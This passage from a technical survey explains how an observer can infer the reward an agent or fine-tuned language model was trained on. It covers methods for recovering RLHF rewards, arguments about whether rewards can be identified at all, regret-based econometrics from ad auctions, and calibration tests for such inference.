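| Model | 70 million parameters | 410 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
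| Before reinforcement learning | 12.38% | 23.65% |
| Trained on the original reward | 6.71% | 22.16% |
| Trained on the recovered reward | 6.15% | 22.29% |
| Trained on a reward recovered from a bad run | 16.51% | 23.60% |

For the smaller model, the recovered reward worked about as well as the original. The results for the larger model also matched closely, but this is weaker evidence because even the original reward hardly reduced that model's toxicity.

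The last row shows what can happen when an observer mistakes an optimisation failure for expertise. In the bad runs, toxicity scores barely changed during fine-tuning, so the "expert" outputs were about as toxic as the earlier ones. The reward recovered from the smaller model was no better than chance at detecting toxicity, and training a new model on it made that model more toxic. Joselowitz and colleagues suggest using such results to detect faulty fine-tuning. But a recovered reward that can't detect toxicity could also mean that the developer had rewarded something unrelated to toxicity, and an observer who assumes expert behaviour can't distinguish the two cases.

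In a later study, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, infer a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single one. They show the observer pairs of answers to the same prompt, one from each model, and assume that the probability of the fine-tuned model's answer winning is a logistic function of the difference in reward. The penalised optimum offers a justification for this. If someone shuffles the pair, the probability that $y_1$ is the fine-tuned model's answer is

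$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}{\pi^*(y_1)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2) + \pi^*(y_2)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)} = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-(r(y_1) - r(y_2))/\lambda\big)}$$

For A and B, the odds that A is the fine-tuned model's answer are $e^7$, or about 1,100 to one. An observer can therefore infer rewards from samples alone by learning to guess which model wrote each one. Bou and colleagues use a fixed temperature in place of $1/\lambda$, so the scale of their inferred reward may be wrong.

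The models tested had up to 8 billion parameters. When the training reward was for helpfulness, the inferred reward ranked the fine-tuned model's answer above the other model's in about 73% of pairs. Even the exact training reward would score below 100% on this measure, because the two models sometimes give similar answers.

Retraining revealed a more serious problem. Bou and colleagues split the toxicity data into five rounds and updated the distribution after each. A model trained on the reward from the first round learned to avoid toxic words by repeating itself, drifting off topic and stopping abruptly. Training with rewards from later rounds progressed much as it did with the original reward.

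The distribution over rewards became much narrower with each round, but all the pairs in each experiment came from one fine-tuned model, so the distribution does not reflect variance between seeds.

In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) base their method directly on the penalised optimum. They train a network to pick out the fine-tuned model's answer from a group of answers otherwise written by the earlier model. Using Llama-2-7B and five known reward models, they found rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.89 between the recovered and original rewards. The rewards agreed on which of two answers was better 84% to 88% of the time.

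Beigi and colleagues also retrained the earlier model on each recovered reward, with the same PPO settings as the original training. GPT-4 preferred the retrained model's answers to the fine-tuned model's 46% to 49% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference. In one comparison, though, retraining only about halved the KL divergence from the fine-tuned model, from 0.046 for the earlier model to 0.024 for the retrained one.

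Beigi and colleagues repeated each experiment with three seeds, and the correlations varied little. Their reported intervals do not separate differences between fine-tuning runs from differences between attempts to recover the reward. Researchers could separate these by fine-tuning several models on each reward and recovering a reward from every model. Beigi and colleagues say they need only a reward that explains how the model's behaviour changed, not the exact training reward, which makes their result closer to a description of the goal the model pursues.

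### A reward from next-token training

Before any reinforcement learning, a language model learns to predict the next token in existing text. This involves no reward function, but Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, show how to derive one from it. The network gives each possible next token a score, and the probabilities come from applying the Boltzmann formula to these scores. Li and colleagues treat the scores as action values, $Q(s,a)$, where the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. With a temperature of 1, the reward for adding token $a$ is then

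$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \ln \sum_{a'} \exp Q(s,a')$$

where $s'$ is the text with the new token added, and $V$ is zero once the answer is complete. Since the token's log-probability is $Q(s,a) - V(s)$, this can also be written as

$$r(s,a) = \ln \pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - V(s')$$

When the rewards are summed over a whole answer, the values of $V$ cancel except for the one at the prompt. The total reward is therefore the answer's log-probability plus a constant for that prompt. The fine-tuning formula would give the same result if $\lambda = 1$ and the reference model assigned every answer the same probability.

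Li and colleagues prove that a form of inverse reinforcement learning would infer this reward by treating the training text as demonstrations. It is the reward the writers of that text would have been pursuing if they had been Boltzmann-rational planners. Li and colleagues propose using it to score answers and to train the model further, and report that it can outperform reward models trained on human preferences. However, it can't reveal a training reward, because this stage of training had none.

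*Beyond Imitation* (2025) applies a related idea to supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to predict the tokens of example answers. It infers a reward by subtracting the log-probabilities of an earlier checkpoint from those of the finished model. This reward was most useful for further training when the checkpoint had seen about half the examples. Checkpoints from before that point inflated the rewards, and later ones were too similar to the finished model to give a clear signal. The training had no penalty that determined the reference model, so the researchers had to choose one, and the inferred reward depended on their choice.

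Reading a reward from a single model becomes misleading after reinforcement learning. In the earlier example, applying Li and colleagues' formula to the fine-tuned model would put A ahead of B by 5. That is the lead of 7 that A gained from the training reward minus the lead of 2 that B already had in the reference model, and we cannot separate the two using the fine-tuned model alone.

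## Handling an unknown training procedure and checking the model

Outside observers seldom know every setting a developer used to train an agent. They can treat the training procedure as a second unknown alongside the reward, or assume only that the agent learned reasonably well. Either way, they should test their model on agents whose rewards they know before relying on it to infer an unknown reward.

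### Averaging over plausible procedures

Write $\varphi$ for the training procedure and $P(\varphi)$ for how plausible the observer finds it. If the developer chose the procedure without regard to the reward, the likelihood is

$$P(D \mid R) = \sum_{\varphi} P(\varphi)\, P(D \mid R, \varphi)$$

In the near and far example, seeing an agent always go to N gave odds of 3.3 to one for $R_N$, because 98% of runs on $R_N$ and 30% of runs on $R_F$ settle there. Suppose the observer doesn't know how much the agent explored during training, and that half the plausible exploration settings leave 30% of $R_F$ runs stuck at N while the other half leave 90% stuck. The average is 60%, so the odds fall to 0.98/0.60, or 1.6 to one.

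The result depends on how the observer weights the settings. If only a tenth of the plausible settings were the bad kind, the odds would be 2.7 to one. The range, here 1.1 to 3.3, is therefore worth reporting along with the average.

With one observed agent, this averaging needs no extra structure. The observer draws a new setting for each simulated run, just as they draw a new seed. With several agents from the same developer, they have to be more careful, because the agents share a procedure even though their seeds differ. The product over agents belongs inside the average over procedures:

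$$P(D_1,\dots,D_m \mid R) = \sum_{\varphi} P(\varphi) \prod_{j=1}^{m} P(D_j \mid R, \varphi)$$

The table shows the odds for $R_N$ when every observed agent has settled on N.

| Agents observed | 30% known to get stuck | Procedure unknown, averaged correctly | Procedure averaged separately for each agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 114 | 2.8 | 7.1 |
| 20 | 19 billion | 11 | 18,000 |

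The pooling error recurs one level up in the last column. Each agent that settles on N makes the bad settings more plausible under $R_F$, so the next such agent is less surprising.

### Why reward and procedure are hard to separate

If 98% of $R_F$ runs got stuck under some plausible setting, the two rewards would predict the same behaviour there. An observer who allowed every conceivable procedure could explain any behaviour with any reward.

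Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who knows a person's policy perfectly and wants to split it into a reward and a planner that turns the reward into the policy. They prove that for every policy and every reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy, because one possible planner produces the observed policy whatever the reward is. The likelihood of a reward is therefore undefined until the observer assigns a probability to each planner.

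The natural response is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward, and argue that this doesn't help. Some of the shortest explanations are useless ones, such as a reward of zero with a planner that ignores rewards, or a reward of 1 for whatever the person does with a planner that takes the best-paid action. For any sensible explanation there is also one of about the same length with the opposite reward, in which the person consistently picks what they like least. (The argument needs a "reasonable" programming language, and nobody has settled what counts as one.)

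The same argument applies to training. Any behaviour can be explained by a procedure that outputs the same policy for every reward, and that explanation reveals nothing about the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs assumptions that observation can't supply. But they were concerned with people, whose planning rule nobody wrote down. For an agent's training reward, the missing assumption is a fact about the developer's code.

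Even partial knowledge of the training code helps. An observer who knows only that the developer used a standard learning algorithm can rule out the explanation with the opposite reward, because such algorithms make an action more probable after it earns more reward than expected.

Evidence from several environments can also help, but Armstrong and Mindermann warn that watching an agent in many tasks won't necessarily resolve the ambiguity. Testing one frozen agent in new environments shows more of its policy, but if the training procedure is unrestricted, the additional behaviour is as easy to explain as the rest. Agents trained in different environments are more useful, provided the developer used the same procedure and reward for each.

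Suppose the developer also trains an agent in a version of the world where F is nearer than N. Exploring agents now reach F first, so perhaps 95% of $R_F$ runs settle on F under either exploration setting, compared with 2% of $R_N$ runs. If the agent settled on F, the odds would be 48 to one for $R_F$, and if it did not, they would be about 20 to one for $R_N$. The observer could work out these odds without knowing which exploration setting the developer had used.

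Independent runs in the original world can give stronger evidence for $R_F$ than for $R_N$. If seven of ten agents settle on F, the reward is almost certainly $R_F$. If all ten settle on N, the reward may be $R_N$, or it may be $R_F$ with poor exploration. The developer's other agents could help decide between these two explanations, if their rewards are public and the observer can count how often they got stuck.

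### Assuming only that the agent learned well

An observer who can't list the plausible training procedures can make the weaker assumption that the agent had low regret. For an agent observed while learning, regret is the average difference between the reward it would have received by repeating the best single action throughout and the reward it did receive. Many learning algorithms drive this difference towards zero, so the observer doesn't need to know which one the agent used.

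Economists developed the idea for auctions. Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, study advertisers who bid for places beside search results and pay when someone clicks. The search engine has data on the bids but not on $v$, the value of a click to the advertiser. Earlier methods assumed an equilibrium, in which every advertiser bids as well as possible given the others' bids. Nekipelov and colleagues assume only that the advertiser's regret is at most some $\varepsilon$.

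For any alternative bid $b'$, the search engine can work out from its records how many more clicks the advertiser would have received by always bidding $b'$, and how much more it would have paid. Call these average changes $\Delta P(b')$ and $\Delta C(b')$. Regret of at most $\varepsilon$ means that, for every $b'$,

$$v\,\Delta P(b') \le \Delta C(b') + \varepsilon$$

In an invented example, a higher bid would have brought 2 more clicks per 100 auctions and cost \$3 more, while a lower bid would have lost 4 clicks and saved \$4. If the advertiser has no regret, it values a click at no more than \$1.50, because otherwise the higher bid would have been better, and at no less than \$1, because otherwise the lower bid would have been better. If the advertiser could have regret of up to \$1 per 100 auctions, the range widens to \$0.75 to \$2.

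If the lower bid would have saved \$7 instead, no value fits with zero regret, because the value would have to be at least \$1.75 and at most \$1.50. The smallest regret that fits is about \$0.33 per 100 auctions, with a value of \$1.67.

The method thus produces a set of pairs of values and regret levels that would explain the bids. The set is convex, so for any level of regret the possible values form a single interval. For a single estimate, Nekipelov and colleagues choose the value with the smallest regret relative to what the best fixed bid would have earned.

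They applied this to a week of bids from nine accounts on Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Advertisers typically bid about 60% of their estimated value. Within an account, nearly 30% of the advertisements had almost no regret, and the rest had regret spread fairly evenly up to about 40%, which the researchers took as a sign that much of the bidding was still in a learning phase. They couldn't check the estimates because they didn't know the advertisers' real values.

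### Testing the method on people with known values

*An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics* (Nisan and Noti, 2018) reports an experiment whose data made such a check possible. In groups of five, 120 people took part in simulated advertising auctions, one per second for 25 minutes. Each person was randomly assigned a value per click of 21, 27, 33, 39 or 45 coins. Some were told their value, while others had to work it out from their earnings. The players never settled into an equilibrium and changed their bids more often as the session went on.

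Nisan and Noti estimated each player's value from the second half of the session, and compared the results with those of equilibrium methods. The errors are root mean squares, as a percentage of the true value:

| Type of auction | Method | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Bidding one's true value is always best | Smallest regret | 23.37% |
| | Average bid | 23.38% |
| The type search engines commonly use | Smallest regret | 25.51% |
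| | Best response to the other bids | 28.94% |
| | Equilibrium in every auction | 30.60% |

The regret method was at least as accurate as the others, though only its advantage over the last method was statistically significant. This is a good result for a method that assumes so little and works the same way for both types of auction.

All the methods did badly for players with low values. In the first type of auction, the regret method's error was around 40% for players with the lowest value and 13% for those with the highest. The low-value players also learned less well, and across both types of auction they lost more than half of what the best fixed bid would have earned them. They tended to overbid, perhaps because bidding sensibly meant getting the worst positions. Differences between the people can't explain this, since the values were assigned at random.

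A player who bids too much behaves like a sensible player with a higher value, so choosing the value with the smallest regret gives an estimate that is too high. An agent stuck at N causes the same problem. If it goes to N in all 20 episodes, its regret is zero under $R_N$ and 0.7 per episode under $R_F$. An observer who accepts only low regret will choose $R_N$, as a planner model would. To keep both possibilities, the observer needs to know how often training on $R_F$ leaves an agent with a regret of 0.7 per episode, which again requires the training-run likelihood.

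A compromise is to treat every level of regret as possible but high levels as less probable. Nisan and Noti did this in *A "Quantal Regret" Method for Structural Econometrics in Repeated Games* (2017) and found it significantly more precise than both minimizing regret and equilibrium methods, on the auction data and on a set of two-player games. However, like the Boltzmann policy distribution, this method bases the probability of an outcome on how much reward the agent received, and training may get stuck more or less often than the method predicts.

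Low regret can also be enough to predict an agent's choices without estimating any rewards. Alaei, Badanidiyuru and colleagues (2019), in *Response Prediction for Low-Regret Agents*, consider an agent that chooses repeatedly among options whose costs change. The observer sees the costs and choices but not the rewards. The algorithm keeps every set of rewards consistent with the past choices and a bound on regret, then predicts the option that is best under the largest share of them. They prove that the regret of these predictions exceeds the agent's own by at most a factor that depends on the number of options and grows only logarithmically with time. The changing costs show how much more the agent values one option than another. If the costs never changed, the observer could predict the most frequent choice.

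### What the actions of a learner reveal

When rewards and costs are fixed, an observer of a low-regret learner may never find out how much better the best action is than the others. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues study an observer who watches a learner's actions and updates an estimate of its reward at every step. They first assume only that the learner is "no-regret", meaning that its average regret goes to zero over time.

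The observer can then find the best action with a simple rule. At each step, they predict a reward of 1 for the learner's last action and 0 for every other action. With one state and rewards between 0 and 1, the total loss from following these predictions is at most 1 more than the learner's total regret. A similar result holds with several states.

An observer can't always infer the sizes of the rewards, however. Suppose a learner with two actions, A and B, always chooses A. It has no regret whether A gives a reward of 1 and B gives 0, or both give 0.5. The observer sees the same actions in both cases, so any estimate of the rewards must stay wrong by a fixed amount in at least one of them, no matter how long the observer watches.

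Guarantees on the values return if the learner makes informative mistakes. The paper's other learner chooses actions by the Boltzmann formula, using estimates that converge to the true rewards. It keeps choosing worse actions sometimes, and how often it does so reveals how much worse they are. With one state, the observer can estimate the difference between two rewards from $N(a)$, the number of times the learner has chosen action $a$:

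$$R(a) - R(a') \approx \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{N(a)}{N(a')}$$

If $\beta = 2$ and the learner has chosen A 880 times and B 120 times, the estimated difference in reward between A and B is about 1. The error in this estimate comes partly from the limited number of choices and partly from the learner's early mistakes. If the learner's estimates improve fast enough, the average error goes to zero. With several states, the same method recovers action values instead of rewards, and it gives more weight to states the learner visits often.

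This guarantee supports the planner model, because an observer who fitted the Boltzmann-rational model and ignored the learning would get the same formula. But it requires the observer to know $\beta$ and the learner's estimates to converge to the truth for every action, and the bound is weak if the learner takes some action very rarely. An agent that stops exploring before it discovers F's reward does not meet the convergence condition.

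Two open conjectures concern the KL divergence between the Boltzmann policy for the observer's estimated reward and the one for the true reward. The first is that, with one state and $|\mathcal{A}|$ actions, some algorithm can keep the total divergence after $T$ steps within a constant multiple of $\beta\sqrt{|\mathcal{A}|\,T}$. With several states, the conjectured bound is $\beta\sqrt{T}$ times a polynomial in the numbers of states and actions. Unlike the proven bounds, neither conjectured bound would get worse when the learner rarely takes some action.

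### Checking the model on simulated and real agents

Before using a training-run likelihood on a real agent, the observer should test whether it can recover known rewards. They draw a reward from the prior and a procedure from the plausible ones, train an agent, and infer its reward from its behaviour as if they didn't know it. The test agents must be separate from those used to estimate the likelihood. If the method fails this test, either the calculation is wrong or the behaviour contains too little information to identify the reward.

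Passing this test shows only that the method works when its assumptions are true, so the observer should also train some agents with procedures outside the plausible range. Similar tests exposed the failures of Giles and Chan's mismatched observers and Xu and Rivera's classifiers.

Simulated agents also show whether the posterior probabilities are calibrated. Among all the cases where the observer gives a reward a probability of about 77%, that reward should be the true one about 77% of the time. The table applies this to agents that went to N in all 20 episodes, with equal numbers of agents trained on each reward:

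| Share of $R_F$ runs stuck | Agents at N that had $R_N$ | Observer who assumes 30% stuck | Observer who averages over both settings | Boltzmann-rational model, $\beta = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 77% | 77% | 62% | Over 99.9% |
| 90% | 52% | 77% | 62% | Over 99.9% |
| Half of each | 62% | 77% | 62% | Over 99.9% |

The observer who averages is calibrated over the whole range of settings but not within either one. The planner model is overconfident in every row.

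Testing a claim of 77% takes about 100 such agents, which gives a standard error of 4 percentage points. Testing a claim of 99.9% would take about 3,000 agents with no mistakes. Calibration alone is not enough, since an observer who ignored the behaviour and always answered 50% would be perfectly calibrated here. The observer should also check how much probability they usually assign to the true reward.

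The observer next compares the real agent's errors with those of the simulated agents. The posterior can't replace this check, because it only ranks the candidates against each other. For instance, every simulated agent in the near and far example slips in 5% of episodes, so under either reward the chance of no slips in 200 episodes is about 1 in 28,500. If the real agent made no slips in 200 episodes, the odds between the two rewards would still be 3.3 to one, even though the simulated training would clearly differ from the real training. The observer can also compare the length of the agents' routes, the loops they get stuck in and where they go when they miss a goal.

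A model that fails this comparison may still give usable estimates. In Nisan and Noti's data, bids fitted the equilibrium model without adjustment in only 13.3% of auctions of the common type. The model's estimates were still only about 5 percentage points less accurate than the regret method's.

Predicting behaviour in new environments is a harder test, provided the observer sets those environments aside before fitting anything. Hartline (2026) reports in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* that a regret-based method by Noti and Syrgkanis predicted bidders' behaviour better than classical methods did when conditions such as supply changed.

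The predictions should be probabilities, so that the observer can penalise overconfidence. Suppose eight of ten separately trained CoinRun agents run past a moved coin. A model that gave each agent an 80% chance of doing so would have assigned this result 73 times as much probability as one that gave each a 99% chance. But good predictions are not evidence that the observer has found the training reward, as the coin and end-of-level rewards show.

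Finally, the observer should compare the fit of the training-run likelihood with that of a planner model. A single agent is a poor basis for this comparison. If an agent goes to N 20 times out of 20, a planner model with reward $R_N$ and a large $\beta$ gives that behaviour a probability close to 1, so it fits better than the training-run likelihood even if the agent was really trained on $R_F$.

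Several agents with a known reward give a fairer test. Suppose ten agents were trained on $R_F$, three of them got stuck at N, and each agent slips once in 20 episodes. With the best single $\beta$ for the planner model, about 1.1, the data are still more than $10^{34}$ times more probable under the training-run likelihood. Giving the planner model a separate $\beta$ for each agent reduces this factor to about 17 billion, which is still large because no $\beta$ explains an agent that prefers the worse goal.

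### When the planner model is the better choice

The planner model takes little compute, since the observer solves for one good policy per reward instead of training many agents. The observer does not need to know the training algorithm, its settings or when training stopped. The same model applies to people, trained agents and conventional planning programs, so an observer can use it to compare agents with very different origins.

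A wrong model of training can also do more harm than a planner model. Suppose that only 1% of runs on $R_F$ get stuck at N. Seeing an agent always go to N should then give odds of 98 to one for $R_N$. An observer who wrongly believes that 90% get stuck will calculate odds of 1.1 to one and so disregard nearly all the evidence. The planner model's odds of trillions to one are far too high, but they strongly favour the right reward.

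The evidence for human behaviour is mixed. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work in which noisy rationality explained several datasets better, and other work in which repeated mistakes led to wrong inferences. The planner model should be most accurate for trained agents once their value estimates are close to correct.

An observer who knows roughly how often training fails can combine the two approaches by using the planner model but limiting the odds that any one agent can contribute. If at most 5% of runs fail under any candidate reward, the limit is about 20 to one. This limit is cautious because it allows for every failed run looking like a success on another reward. It also prevents the worst errors without requiring the observer to simulate any training.

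The choice depends on what the observer wants to know and what they know about the training:

| Situation | Suitable model |
|---|---|
| They want the training reward, know the procedure and can afford to repeat it | Training-run likelihood |
| They want the training reward but know the procedure only roughly | Training-run likelihood averaged over plausible settings, reported with the range of odds |
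| They want the training reward but know only that failures are rare | Planner model with a limit on the odds from each agent |
| They have a long record of an agent that learned well by an unknown method | Low-regret assumption, which may reveal only the best actions |
| They want the pursued goal of a competent agent | Planner model, tested in situations unlike training |
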